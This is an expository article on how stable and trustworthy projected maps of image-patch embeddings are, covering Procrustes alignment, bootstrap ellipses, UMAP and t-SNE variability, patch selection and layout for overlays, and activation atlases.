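Sankaran's preprint gives a different formula, R = UᵀV, with U and V from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. This cannot be right in general. Flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves the decomposition valid and UVᵀ unchanged, but it can change UᵀV. In the example above, the preprint's formula turns the second map either the right way or upside down, depending on which signs the software picks. The error is probably in the text and not in the analysis, since wrongly turned maps would be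 unlikely to have given the good coverage that Sankaran reports for the first simulation below. Code written from the preprint needs the standard formula instead.

How well can a rotation work? Maystre and colleagues proved a bound that depends on how well the two runs agree about dot products. If these differ by δ on average (as a root mean square), and the embeddings have D dimensions, then after alignment the average squared distance between matching points is at most

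√(2D) · δ

On a plane, D is 2, so the bound on the mean squared distance is 2δ. With δ = 0.02, that is 0.04, so matching points could be 0.2 apart, again as a root mean square. This is quite far for such a small disagreement, but it is the worst case, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of patches.

They also tried alignment on a film recommender, retrained each month on the latest half-year of ratings. Without alignment, embeddings from different months were useless for finding similar films. Procrustes alignment worked better than the other methods they compared. But the recommender is a favourable case because rotation leaves its objective exactly unchanged. Rotation does affect the objective of a convolutional network, because the max(0, ·) step treats each column separately.

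With B maps instead of two, the aim is to find a rotation for each map and one average map M that together minimise

Σ_b ‖X_b R_b − M‖²

This has no closed formula. According to *Procrustes Analysis with Deformations* (2022), exact methods for the rigid case are all iterative. The usual procedure starts with one map as a provisional M, rotates every map towards it with the two-map solution, replaces M with the average of the rotated maps, and repeats until M stops changing.

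### Three bootstraps

A bootstrap imitates a new sample by drawing from the old one with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. Sankaran adapted existing bootstraps for PCA to learned features. The most direct version is the nonparametric bootstrap:

1. Split the data into a learning set and a held-out set.
2. Draw B resampled versions of the learning set and train a new extractor on each.
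3. Run all B extractors on the same held-out patches, and apply PCA to each table of embeddings.
4. Align the B maps with generalised Procrustes.
5. For each patch, calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix C of its B positions, and draw an ellipse from them.

If the positions are roughly normally distributed, the 95% ellipse contains every point p for which

(p − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (p − m) ≤ 5.99

Its edge is about 2.45 standard deviations from the centre. The familiar two standard deviations would cover only 86% of positions on a plane.

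The held-out set guards against overfitting, which could produce a strong gradient in the response label even if the label were unrelated to the images. However, patches in the learning set get no ellipses, so Sankaran suggests treating each one as about as uncertain as the held-out patches near it.

Training B networks is expensive, so Sankaran also tried a parametric bootstrap, which needs only one. It assumes that the embeddings come from a few true coordinates L plus random noise:

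Z = L Vᵀ + E

The researcher resamples the rows of Z for the held-out patches, keeps the first K components of the result as an estimate of L, and treats the remainder as noise. To imitate a new training run, they add randomly drawn entries of this noise to the coordinates and shuffle the columns. They then align the results and draw the ellipses as before. A weakness of this method is that it assumes retraining moves patches in the same way as this noise. The noise also includes the third and all later components, which may well hold real differences between tissues.

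The compromise bootstrap uses S extractors, more than one but fewer than B. For each replicate, the researcher picks one of the S at random, takes its coordinates, and adds noise drawn from the residuals of all S.

The nonparametric bootstrap resamples the training data and retrains the model each time, so its ellipses do not show how much of the movement comes from the data and how much from the random start. Retraining on identical data with new seeds would isolate the effect of the random start.

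### A simulation with known positions

To check whether 95% ellipses really contain the truth 95% of the time, Sankaran needed data with known positions. The first simulation uses a table of N = 1,000 samples and D = 100 columns instead of images:

X = U Σ Vᵀ + E

U and V are random, and Σ has K = 2 singular values, both equal to 100. This is the unstable case described above. Equal singular values determine the plane but not the axes within it, so alignment is necessary. A simulated extractor takes the first two components of X, adds a little random noise, and shuffles the columns. Each bootstrap produces B = 1,000 replicates.

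| Bootstrap | Extractors used | Share of 95% ellipses that contain the true position |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric | 1,000 | 95.2% |
| Parametric | 1 | 96.4% |
| Compromise | 100 | 99.9% |

The nonparametric and parametric results are close to the target, but the compromise ellipses are too large. Sankaran has no explanation for this. The compromise method may count some variation twice, since the 100 extractors already differ before it adds any noise.

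The good coverage is partly due to the set-up. In Sankaran's script, *low rank model*, the table X stays the same while the extractors add fresh jitter, so the size of a nonparametric ellipse reflects only the jitter. The distance from the centre of the ellipse to the true position comes from the noise in X, which re-extraction cannot average out. Coverage near 95% therefore requires the jitter and the noise to be about equally large, and the script appears to give both a standard deviation of 0.1. There is no reason to expect such a match with real images.

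These percentages are also averages over individual points. If each of 144 patches has an accurate 95% ellipse, about seven patches should lie outside theirs. A claim about the whole layout needs larger ellipses. If the positions are normally distributed, making each ellipse 1.63 times as wide is enough for all 144 to contain their patches at once with 95% probability.

Vishwanath and Arias-Castro (2025), in *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling*, developed simultaneous regions of this kind for maps made from noisy distances. They guarantee that, with a chosen probability, a single rotation, reflection or shift puts every true point inside its region. In one example, they reconstructed the positions of 30 US cities from inaccurate distances and drew regions meant to contain all 30 in 90% of cases. They proved that their bootstraps work, whereas Sankaran relied only on simulations.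 However, their proof assumes that the true points lie in the space of the map and that the errors in the distances are independent, neither of which holds for a retrained network.

### A simulation with images

Sankaran's second simulation is closer to practice and uses the 10,000 artificial microscope images, each in colour and 64 by 64 pixels in size. For each image, the program draws a random landscape of hills and valleys and scatters between 50 and 1,000 cells, more densely on the hills. Each cell type also has a landscape B_r of its own, and a cell at position x is of type r with probability

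B_r(x)^τ / Σ_s B_s(x)^τ

where the sum runs over all cell types s. The setting τ controls how mixed the types are. Suppose the three landscapes have heights 2, 1 and 1 at some spot. With τ = 0 each type has a probability of one third, with τ = 1 the highest one has 50%, and with τ = 3 it has 80%. Low values therefore give intermingled cells and high values tend to give separate areas. Other settings control how rough the landscapes are, how far their hills extend, how common each type is, and how large its cells are. The response label is a weighted sum of the settings, with weights that Sankaran chose by hand.

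Sankaran trained all three kinds of extractor in three sizes, on 15%, 50% or 90% of the images. The nonparametric ellipses were larger than the parametric ones, the reverse of the first simulation, and the compromise ellipses were again the largest. The parametric method, which resamples the noise from a single extractor, had understated how much the map changes when the whole process is repeated. Sankaran recommends using the nonparametric ellipses whenever they disagree with the parametric ones.

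There is no coverage figure here because the learned features do not correspond one to one to the settings, so a patch has no true position on the map. However, the maps from retrained extractors differed more than the parametric method predicted, which is fairly direct evidence that one extractor is not enough.

The ellipses were clearly smaller for random convolutional features than for the two neural networks. Model size and the share of images used for training had little effect on the ellipses.

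### Which breast cancer patches moved

The 144 breast cancer patches gave a similar ranking. Random convolutional features had the most stable map, and the variational autoencoder generally had the least stable. This is probably because distances between random-feature embeddings average over 512 filters, so another 512 random snippets produce nearly the same distances, but the networks can learn different things from one run to the next.

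On the random-feature map, the ellipses were narrow along the horizontal axis, which ran from tumour-rich to immune-rich patches, and wider along the vertical axis, especially near the top. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about the horizontal order of the patches but less so about vertical differences. On the convolutional network's map, the immune-rich patches at the bottom right moved most. The autoencoder's map was least certain in its lower part, where patches had many cell types and a larger share of immune cells. Sankaran advises more scepticism about immune-rich samples when using either network, and suggests that random features may be better for visual comparison.

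Stability alone is a poor reason to choose an extractor, because a program that counted dark pixels would give the same map every time but show very little about the tissue.

The three bootstraps identified broadly the same uncertain regions for the convolutional network and the random features, but not for the autoencoder, where the compromise ellipses were much larger than the others. Sankaran suspects that the Procrustes alignment failed there. A large ellipse can result from a patch that moves between runs or from a map that the alignment turned the wrong way, and looking at a few of the aligned maps helps to tell which.

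### What a rotation cannot correct

A retrained map can differ from the old one in scale as well as rotation. If one run produces activations that are 10% larger throughout, a patch 10 units from the centre moves outwards by 1 unit, while a patch 1 unit from the centre moves by only 0.1. Rotation doesn't remove this difference, so it produces long ellipses that point away from the centre and grow towards the edge of the map. These would make the patches at the edge look unreliable when only the scale had changed. Existing alignment methods that also fit a scale factor would remove the difference. Sankaran acknowledges that assuming simple rotations may be problematic and that more powerful kinds of alignment are worth exploring.

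Ellipses also don't show whether patches move together. Two neighbouring patches might each shift by 2 units between runs, but always in the same direction, and so stay neighbours on every map. Their ellipses would look the same if they moved independently and often swapped places. For a claim about a group, a better measure is how many of a patch's ten nearest neighbours in one run are still among its ten nearest in the next. It needs no alignment and works on the full embeddings as well as on the map.

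The patches are also not independent, because each tumour contributes 16 of them. As the paper describes the method, Sankaran resampled individual patches rather than patients. If 28 training patients contribute 16 patches each, a given patient has about a one in 12 million chance of being left out of a resampled training set. Resampling whole patients would leave out about ten of the 28 each time. The published ellipses therefore show how much the map varies when the extractor is retrained on practically the same patients, and the map could change considerably more with new ones.

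The held-out patches in every replicate also come from the same nine patients. With so few patients, the unstable immune-rich region could be mostly tissue from one or two of them, and the finding might then be more about those tumours than about immune cells. Colouring the patches by patient would show whether one or two patients dominate the region.

### Repeated runs of UMAP and t-SNE

Sankaran's maps all use PCA, which, unlike UMAP, adds no randomness. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) found that UMAP maps made with different random seeds could look substantially different even though the loss, the quantity UMAP is designed to minimise, hardly varied. Picking the run with the lowest loss is therefore not a good way to decide which map to trust.

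McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced UMAP, argued that it was significantly more stable than t-SNE. They tested this on only one dataset, of blood-cell measurements, by mapping part of it, aligning the result with the same points on a map of the full dataset, and measuring the remaining difference. In a later comparison, Hasan and colleagues resampled data and found that the distances between points varied substantially more with UMAP than with t-SNE. Neither result shows that either method is stable in general, and both methods produced wildly different maps of Bergam and colleagues' nearly equidistant points.

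In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets of 100 to 11 million points. For most datasets, they made 1,000 maps with the default settings, aligned each with the first by Procrustes, and measured how much the maps still differed. Stability varied greatly between datasets. With 200 points on circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two analysts with the same data and settings could report different numbers of groups.

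In their other main example, they sampled points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that is densest in the middle and thins out evenly. UMAP drew nearly the same map every time, but the map had dense and sparse areas that do not exist in the distribution. The runs probably agreed because they all used the same points. Any random sample has accidental clumps and gaps, which affect UMAP's graph of neighbours, so each run reproduces them. Someone who reran UMAP ten times on one set of patch embeddings could see the same group each time and wrongly conclude that it would also appear in other tissue.

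### Median maps and added noise

Nylund and colleagues propose a median map for maps that change from run to run. They align all the runs and give each point the median of its positions. Suppose a patch lands at −5 on the horizontal axis in 60% of runs and at 5 in the rest. Its median position is −5, but its mean is −1, which falls in the gap between two groups and matches none of the runs.

They add that a median position always occurs in at least one run, but this isn't true if you take the median of each coordinate separately. For a patch at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) in three runs, the median is (1, 1), which occurs in none of them. In practice, means, medians and two other kinds of average gave much the same results. On most measures of quality, median maps were about as good as single runs.

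Taking the median of 1,000 maps doesn't remove the accidental clumps in the Gaussian cloud, because the maps are nearly identical. The remedy is to add a little random noise to the data before each run, at 1% or 5% of a chosen standard deviation, and then take the median. The noise moves neighbouring points past each other, so the clumps differ from run to run and the median smooths them out. Groups with wide gaps between them should survive. At these levels, the noise reduced the false structure without much effect on the average quality scores. With more noise, the maps kept fewer local neighbours but often scored better on measures of clusters and overall distances.

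The right amount of noise for a patch overlay depends on what the overlay is meant to show. A claim that two particular patches are alike depends on local neighbours, which strong noise disrupts, but a broad gradient can tolerate more noise. Nylund and colleagues tested only UMAP with its default settings and have not yet tested whether people read the new maps more accurately.

They also compare several ways of drawing the variation. Confidence ellipses work well for points that move slightly around one position, but a patch that jumps between two groups gets a long ellipse across the empty space between them. Small maps of several runs, placed side by side, make such a jump visible. For an overlay, this means drawing the same thumbnails at their positions in, say, four runs, including one that differs a lot from the reference.

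*Visualizing stability* (Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt, 2025) presents a way to estimate how uncertainty in the input affects each position on a t-SNE map without rerunning the projection hundreds of times. The computation grows with the cube of the number of points, so it is demanding beyond about 10,000 points but easily manageable for 144 patches. The method relies on a linear approximation, so it suits small shifts better than jumps from one group to another.

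Added noise only approximates the changes caused by retraining or new data. If several trained extractors are available, projecting the embeddings from each is a more realistic test because it shows how retraining actually moves the patches. Leaving out a few patients at a time tests more realistically how the map changes with new data.

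## Choosing which patches to show and where to draw them

Even when a map changes little with new training runs and new patients, readers interpret it through the few patches that someone chose to draw. A square plot 900 pixels wide has room for 225 pictures that are 60 pixels wide and don't overlap, so if the map has 2,000 patches, at least 1,775 of them must remain dots or be left out. All 2,000 would fit at 20 pixels wide, but each pixel in the picture of a 512 by 512 pixel tissue patch would then stand for about 650 original ones.

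The limit of 225 also assumes that the pictures fill the square evenly. Projected patches cluster in some places and leave others empty, so fewer than 225 fit at their own coordinates.

Zooming helps on a screen. *Introducing ImageSpace* (2026) presents a browser-based viewer that draws nearly 50,000 paintings on one zoomable canvas. If the whole map filled a 900-pixel square, each painting would average about 4 by 4 pixels. Enlarging the paintings to 60 pixels takes a 15-fold zoom, and the square then holds about 225 paintings, less than 0.5% of the collection. Users can reach every picture this way, but they have to decide where to look and may easily skip regions that don't fit the interpretation they are forming.

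### Rules for selecting patches

| Rule | Patches it selects | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any patch, with equal probability | Rare patches and outliers |
| One per grid cell | One patch from each occupied cell | How many patches the cell contains, and how much they vary |
| Nearest the cluster centre | The most central patches of each cluster | Variation within clusters, and patches between them |
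| Spread-out | Patches some minimum distance apart | Density, and whether close neighbours look alike |
| Hand-picked | Patches that the researcher finds telling | Patches that contradict the interpretation |

The tissue-slide analysis package histox draws one tile per cell on a grid that is 50 cells wide by default. The recommended setting takes the first valid tile in each cell because this is fastest, while another setting takes the tile nearest the cell's centre. If the files list the tiles slide by slide, the recommended setting favours slides near the top of the list, so a few patients could supply a large part of the overlay. Picking a random tile from each cell avoids this.

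*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses random picks and also makes up for the missing density. The researchers trained a network so that certain axes of its embedding matched concepts they had chosen. They divided the plane formed by two such axes into 50 by 50 blocks, drew one random image in each, and left empty blocks black. Next to it they put a histogram of how many images fell into each block. It showed that most images were near the centre, where neither concept is present. On the picture grid alone, a crowded block in the centre takes up no more space than a block at the edge with a single image. (Activation atlases also use a grid, but fill each cell with a generated picture of its average embedding.)

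Patches nearest a cluster's centre are typical of the cluster on the map, so they illustrate it well but are a poor test of whether the rest of the cluster looks like them. If the cluster is a ring, or two groups that the projection pushed together, its centre may contain an unusual patch or none at all. Drawing more central patches helps little, because patches near the centre are also near one another.

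Farthest-point sampling is one way to spread out the selection. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly adds the patch farthest from its nearest selected neighbour. Suppose five patches lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and sampling starts at 2. It picks 10 next and then 0, so it quickly finds the outlier but leaves the crowded stretch thinly covered.

*Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) notes that machine learning papers often add hand-picked samples to their maps. If only five of the 50 patches in a region show some pattern, a researcher can still put three of them side by side, and they will look like convincing evidence. Hand-picked patches can illustrate what the researcher means by a pattern, but readers can't tell from them how common it is.

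### An experiment with dots

Yuan, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots*, compared seven rules for choosing which dots to keep when most are removed from a scatterplot. They tested 100 participants on plots of eight datasets, most of which they had projected with t-SNE. Participants judged which of two marked squares had been denser before the dots were removed. They were right 98.6% of the time with random sampling, the best rule, and 94.8% of the time with the worst, so the choice of rule hardly matters for this task.

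The choice of sampling rule matters more for outliers. Participants marked between 23% and 49% of them, depending on the rule. These figures are scaled up to allow for outliers that none of the rules kept. Random sampling was significantly worse than three of the other rules. For overall shape, participants preferred blue noise sampling, which spaces the dots evenly. Its average ranking score was 6.37 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for the runner-up.

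These results are for dots, and a 60-pixel picture takes up as much space as about 130 of the dots in the study. The thinned plots had between 1,125 and 3,796 dots, numbers Yuan and colleagues chose by asking 160 people how few dots could still resemble the full plot. An overlay of 225 pictures has far fewer points than that, so it shows the shape of the cloud poorly. It is better to draw every patch as a faint dot underneath and use the pictures only to show what the patches look like.

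### How many pictures a region needs

Suppose a fifth of the patches in a region contain dead tissue and the rest do not. If we draw k of them at random, the probability that none of the pictures shows dead tissue is

(1 − 0.2)^k

With three pictures, the chance of missing the dead tissue is 0.8³, or about 51%. It takes 14 pictures to bring that chance below 5%. If dead tissue appears in only one patch in 20, it takes 59 pictures, which is more than a quarter of all that fit on the plot.

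By the same formula, a few matching patches are weak evidence that a region is uniform. If three random patches all look alike, up to 63% of the region could still consist of something else, at 95% confidence. With 25 matching patches, the limit falls to 11%.

Grossmann and colleagues used samples of 25 to check two groups of shirts on a map of clothing images, one with long sleeves and the other with short sleeves or none. Every sampled shirt fitted its group's description, so they argued that any image from a group could represent it. The samples are good evidence that sleeve length separates the groups, but a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 5% of the shirts.

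The formula assumes that the patches are independent, but patches from the same tumour are not. Suppose dead tissue fills every patch from one patient in five and is absent from all the others. If three pictures come from the same patient, there is an 80% chance that none of them shows dead tissue, the same as for a single picture. Sampling patients first, and then one patch from each, makes better use of the space.

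Slides also differ in how many tiles they contribute. histox's *Tutorial 5* shows how to cap the number, for example at 100 per slide, to save memory. A cap also stops a few large slides from dominating the map, but it may leave out rare tissue. If the 100 tiles are a random sample, a tissue type that makes up 1% of a large slide has a 37% chance of being absent.

### Exact positions or a regular grid

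The simplest way to draw the chosen patches is to paste each one at its feature coordinates and let them overlap. Nextjournal's notebook *Image t-SNE* runs t-SNE on a random 1,000 of 9,144 images and pastes them onto a canvas of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The longer side of each picture is at most 100 pixels. If the pictures were square and landed at random across the canvas, only about 28% would be completely visible. The share is probably lower on a real map, where the pictures cluster.

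Images pasted later cover earlier ones. The notebook sorts its random sample back into the order of the file list before pasting. If the list goes through the images category by category, the last categories end up on top, and a mixed cluster may seem to consist mostly of images from those categories. Pasting the images in random order would remove this bias, but they would still overlap.

Snapping the pictures to a grid removes the overlap. Quasimondo's *Raster Fairy* (2016) turns a t-SNE point cloud into a regular grid while trying to keep neighbours together. Quasimondo wrote it because overlapping pictures often made it impossible to inspect a single image. Nextjournal uses it to rearrange the same 1,000 images into 40 columns and 25 rows, so every one is visible.

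Placing patches on a grid hides density and gaps. For example, six patches at 1, 2, 3, 20, 21 and 22 on a line would occupy grid cells 1 to 6, so the gap of 17 units between the two groups would shrink to a single step, the same as between any other neighbours. On a PCA map this discards a real difference, and even on a t-SNE map readers lose the hint that there may be two groups. A grid therefore needs a plot of the original positions beside it.

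### De-cluttering in ConceptExtract

Some tools combine the two approaches. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, built a program called ConceptExtract, in which people look through image patches and label the visual concepts they recognise. It arranges the patches as follows:

1. Project the embeddings with t-SNE.
2. Divide the screen into rectangular cells of equal size.
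3. Put the patches in random order.
4. Draw each patch in the cell that contains its coordinates. If another patch is already there, use the nearest empty cell.
5. When no cells are left, hide the remaining patches until the user zooms in, which makes more cells available.

Each patch takes one cell, so our 225-cell plot shows the first 225 patches in the random order. These patches are a simple random sample of all patches, unlike those chosen by a rule that takes one patch from each occupied cell. If 30% of all patches show trees, about 30% of the patches on the plot will too.

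The positions are less reliable. Suppose 49 of the selected patches have coordinates in the same cell and all the surrounding cells are free. The patches spread out into a disc, and the outermost ones end up four cells from their correct cell. With 60-pixel cells, that is 240 pixels, or more than a quarter of the width of the plot. Once there are at least as many patches as cells, the pictures fill the screen, including any gaps between clusters. A patch placed late may land in the middle of an unrelated group because the nearest free cell was there.

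This is a reasonable compromise for ConceptExtract, whose users want to find and label similar patches and can zoom in. In a printed figure, though, a displaced picture could mislead readers into thinking that two kinds of patch have similar embeddings. Drawing a thin line from each picture to its true position would prevent this, and so would leaving out pictures that have to move more than a cell or two.

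Zhao and colleagues cut road images into over 4 million patches to study their network for detecting lost cargo. Before computing the layout, they kept all of the roughly 1,000 patches with lost cargo and sampled the others, which left 2,533. This raised the share of patches with lost cargo from about one in 4,000 to about two in five. That makes sense for studying cargo, but the size of the cargo region on such a map doesn't indicate how common cargo is.

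### Density regions with pictures at the side

Grossmann and colleagues leave the map to the data and move the pictures to its edges. Their method needs labels, such as "dog" or "piano", and a hierarchy that groups the labels into broader concepts. It projects the embeddings with UMAP and then estimates, for each concept, how densely its images lie around every point x on the plane:

f(x) = (1 / nh) Σ_j K((x − x_j) / h)

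Here x_1 to x_n are the positions of the concept's n images, K is a bell-shaped function, and h controls how far each image's influence extends. The program draws an outline around every area where the density exceeds a threshold t. The outlined areas are called splatters, and one concept can have several.

Each splatter can have an inset with up to nine pictures, one for each of its most common labels, and a bar under each picture shows the label's share of the splatter. If 120 of 200 images are cats and 10 are foxes, each label gets one picture, but the bars show 60% and 5%. Without the bars, a picture that represents hundreds of patches would look the same as one that represents only itself, which is a problem with most overlays. The splatter is also titled with the most specific concept that covers at least 95% of its images.

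The program shows at most six insets at a time, so there are never more than 54 pictures in them, even on a map of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One picture per label can't show how much the images with that label vary. The outlines depend on h and t, which the user can adjust. A small h splits a concept into more splatters, and a high t makes small, isolated ones disappear.

Grossmann and colleagues argue that samples and grids of images can leave out rare categories, and their own method revealed some. One of its four users noticed a small, separate splatter of fish held by humans. But the study had only those four users and didn't compare the method with an ordinary overlay, so it doesn't show that people find more rare categories this way. The method also requires detailed labels, which many sets of tissue patches lack.

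### Ten thumbnails of distant galaxies

Ting's textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2026) includes complete code for a patch overlay that uses a rule to choose which images to show. The data are 2,873 small images cut from James Webb Space Telescope photographs. Some show arcs, which form when a massive object's gravity bends the light of a galaxy behind it. Ting converts each image into 512 numbers with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their descriptions, and maps the results with UMAP.

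The images belong to 50 classes of similar appearance, and each class has a rating from 1 to 5 for how likely its members are to contain arcs. The code goes through all the images in random order and selects one if it meets two conditions:

- fewer than two images with the same rating have been selected so far;
- it is at least 2 map units away from every image already selected.

The code selects at most ten thumbnails, or 0.35% of the images, and frames each in the colour of its rating. It can select fewer than ten, for instance if all images with some rating lie within 2 units of thumbnails it has already chosen. The random order comes from a fixed seed, so anyone can reproduce the selection or change the seed to get another for comparison.

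Ting reads the thumbnails as confirmation that "nearby points are objects of similar appearance". This is hard to confirm from the thumbnails, because the selection rule never shows two images less than 2 units apart. Ten widely spaced pictures can show a broad trend, such as bright, elongated objects in one part of the map and dark, blurry ones in another. To test whether neighbours look alike, we would have to draw them together, for example by placing each selected image next to its three nearest neighbours in the 512-number embedding.

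Another figure in the tutorial gives better evidence. It shows five random objects from each of five classes, and the objects in each class look alike. Objects in the same class also lie close together on the map.

Giving each rating two thumbnails also gives rare ratings as much space as common ones. Vision-language models rated whole classes rather than single images, so a thumbnail framed as "definitely arcs" may not contain an arc.

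### Showing what the extractor received

A picture on an overlay can show less than the feature extractor used. Nextjournal crops its images to fit grid cells of 72 by 56 pixels, so a square photograph loses 22% of its height and an upright one loses more. If two photographs are neighbours because of something near the top edge, the crop may hide it. Shrinking also removes detail. When a 512-pixel tissue patch becomes a 60-pixel thumbnail, a biological cell 25 pixels wide ends up about 3 pixels wide. Readers can still see whether tumour and immune cells are mixed, but probably not the shape of a single cell.

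A figure from *Slideflow*, a toolkit for digital pathology, shows a map made of tissue tiles with three areas magnified, including one rich in tumours with the human papillomavirus and one in the transition to tumours without it. Readers can examine the tissue in these areas, but they depend on the researchers' choice of what to magnify.

A picture can also show more than the extractor received. In one study, Zhao and colleagues cut photographs into irregular segments, enlarged each to the network's input size, and filled the empty space with grey. If an overlay showed a segment of fish skin within its original photograph, a reader might notice the angler's hands and conclude that the network groups these patches by hands, even though the hands were not in the input. The network also processes the outline that the grey creates, so two segments could be neighbours partly because they have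 similar shapes.

To keep some of the surroundings in the road scenes, Zhao and colleagues cut out rectangles of three sizes. The network takes inputs of a fixed size, so small rectangles are enlarged more than big ones. A nearby box and a distant one can then be the same size in both the network's input and the overlay. The same applies to Ting's galaxies, which differ greatly in apparent size but all fill images of 64 by 64 pixels.

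The safest choice is to draw each patch exactly as the extractor received it, after any cropping, scaling and padding. If pathologists need the surrounding tissue to recognise a structure, a wider view with the patch outlined can go next to it.

### What the caption should disclose

In the caption for the breast cancer overlay, Sankaran refers to "representative samples" without explaining how they were chosen or how many there are. "Representative" could describe samples chosen by almost any of the rules above. A caption should give the selection rule, along with the seed if the selection was random, or state that the researcher picked the patches by hand.

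It should also give the number of patches at each stage. For the road scenes, these are over 4 million in the data, 2,533 on the map, and however many fit on the screen. Sampling before the projection affects the map, whereas sampling afterwards only affects which parts of it have pictures.

If the layout moves pictures, the caption should give the median and largest shift as shares of the plot's width. Both are easy to compute from the two sets of positions. The caption should also state whether the extractor was trained on the patches shown. Sankaran's map uses only held-out patches, while the *Slideflow* map uses training images, according to its caption.

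A caption for our 900-pixel plot might read: "The plot shows 225 of 2,000 held-out patches from 40 patients, selected at random (seed 1) and moved to the nearest free cell of a 15-by-15 grid. The median shift is 4% of the plot's width, and the maximum is 27%. Each picture shows the extractor's full input. Grey dots mark the original positions of all 2,000 patches."

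## Maps built from synthetic images instead of real patches

A viewer can't tell from a patch which parts of it affected the embedding, even if the patch is drawn exactly as the extractor received it. A tissue patch may contain immune cells, a fold and a pale stain, while the extractor responds only to the immune cells. If three neighbouring patches happen to have folds, a viewer may wrongly conclude that the extractor groups folds together.

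An activation atlas fills the map with synthetic images to avoid this problem. Ideally, each image contains only what the extractor responds to in that part of the plane.

### How to build an activation atlas

Carter and colleagues built theirs for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The procedure in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has five steps:

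1. Run a million random training photographs through the network. For each one, record a layer's activations at one random position away from the edges.
2. Project the resulting vectors to two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the original vectors in each cell.
4. For each cell, generate an image that produces activations like the average.
5. Draw each image in its cell, optionally at a size that reflects how many vectors the cell contains.

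Step 4 is called feature inversion. It starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels little by little. If v is the cell's average and h is the activation vector that the synthetic image produces, the aim is to maximise

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The cosine is 1 when h and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Without it, a long h could score highly even if it pointed mostly in another direction. Suppose v = (1, 0), one image produces h = (3, 4), and another produces h = (2, 0). The dot products are 3 and 2, so the first image would score higher, although the larger component of its activation is perpendicular to v. With n = 2, the scores become 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 and 2 × 1² = 2, and the second image scores higher.

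Minimising the squared distance ‖h − v‖² is another option, but it also pushes h to match the length of v. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have length 2, but their average, (1, 1), has length 1.41. The image would then be optimised to produce weaker activations than either real input did.

The optimiser also needs some restraint, because it can otherwise find noisy patterns that excite the network but look like nothing. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, describe a common remedy: at every step, the program slightly shifts, rescales and rotates the image, so patterns that depend on exact pixel positions don't survive. (Their printed formula minimises a product that should be maximised, so anyone writing code should use the one above.)

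### What the averages show and what they hide

Averaging the embeddings in a grid cell preserves the features its patches share and weakens the others. Suppose an extractor has one feature for immune cells, one for folds and one for ink, and four patches have the embeddings (5, 4, 0), (5, 0, 0), (5, 0, 4) and (5, 0, 0). Their average is (5, 1, 1). An image that matches this average should show immune cells clearly and only hints of folds and ink. Stain colour has no effect on the average if the extractor ignores it.

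The same averaging can produce a vector that matches no real patch. If half the patches in a grid cell are pure tumour and half are pure immune tissue, their average may equal that of a grid cell full of mixed patches. In the breast cancer example, this would make two separate kinds of tissue look like the intermingled kind. The risk is greater when the projection places dissimilar patches side by side. Rare patches also disappear, because one patch in 50 contributes only 2% of the average.

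Carter and colleagues compare the grid to the bins of a histogram and warn that a poor choice of grid can hide important features. They also tried clustering the original vectors, which should group fewer unrelated ones together, but found the resulting images subjectively worse and less interpretable. This is a reason to prefer the grid for readability, but it isn't evidence that the grid's images are more accurate.

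The program also labels each cell with the class that its activations most support. It estimates this support by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it, adding up the products, and averaging over the cell.

The best evidence that an atlas can reveal something real comes from an experiment in which researchers used one to make a testable prediction. On a map of activations that distinguish grey whales from great white sharks, one synthetic image resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". They tested ten such additions, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. When they used the best corner and size for each photograph, about half switched. They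 did not find an effective addition for every pair of classes.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used atlases to compare a network with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer to one with 2,048. Both classified 99.0% of handwritten digits correctly, but only the wide network's atlas had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. They also found that wider networks' features were more useful for new tasks, which supports the impression that these networks retain more detail. A map of real digits would probably have shown the same groups, though, just as van der Maaten and Hinton's map showed the 2s with a loop.

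### What the optimiser adds

Many different images can produce nearly the same activations, so the result of feature inversion depends on the random starting point and the constraints as well as the target activations. This is why synthetic images often have repeated motifs and odd colours.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tested whether networks correctly classify images made to represent their own classes. The standard method builds each image from waves of different frequencies. ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned only 21% of this method's images to the intended class, and 29% of those from a newer version. On a t-SNE map of five dog breeds, the standard method's images all fell on one spot, away from the images of real dogs.

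Their own method matches the distribution of the synthetic image's activations to that of real reference images. For each channel (the output of one filter), it sorts both sets of values and penalises the differences. If the real values are 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the synthetic ones are 4, 4, 5 and 5, the penalty pushes three of the four synthetic values down, which discourages a motif from filling the whole picture. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of these images correctly. The 58 participants in a study found them easier to understand than images from older methods, but none of the three main tasks compared them with real images as explanations.

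In an atlas, matching real images can bring back the incidental content that averaging was meant to remove. If most pictures that activate a beak detector also contain grass, the synthetic image will tend to contain grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the detector.

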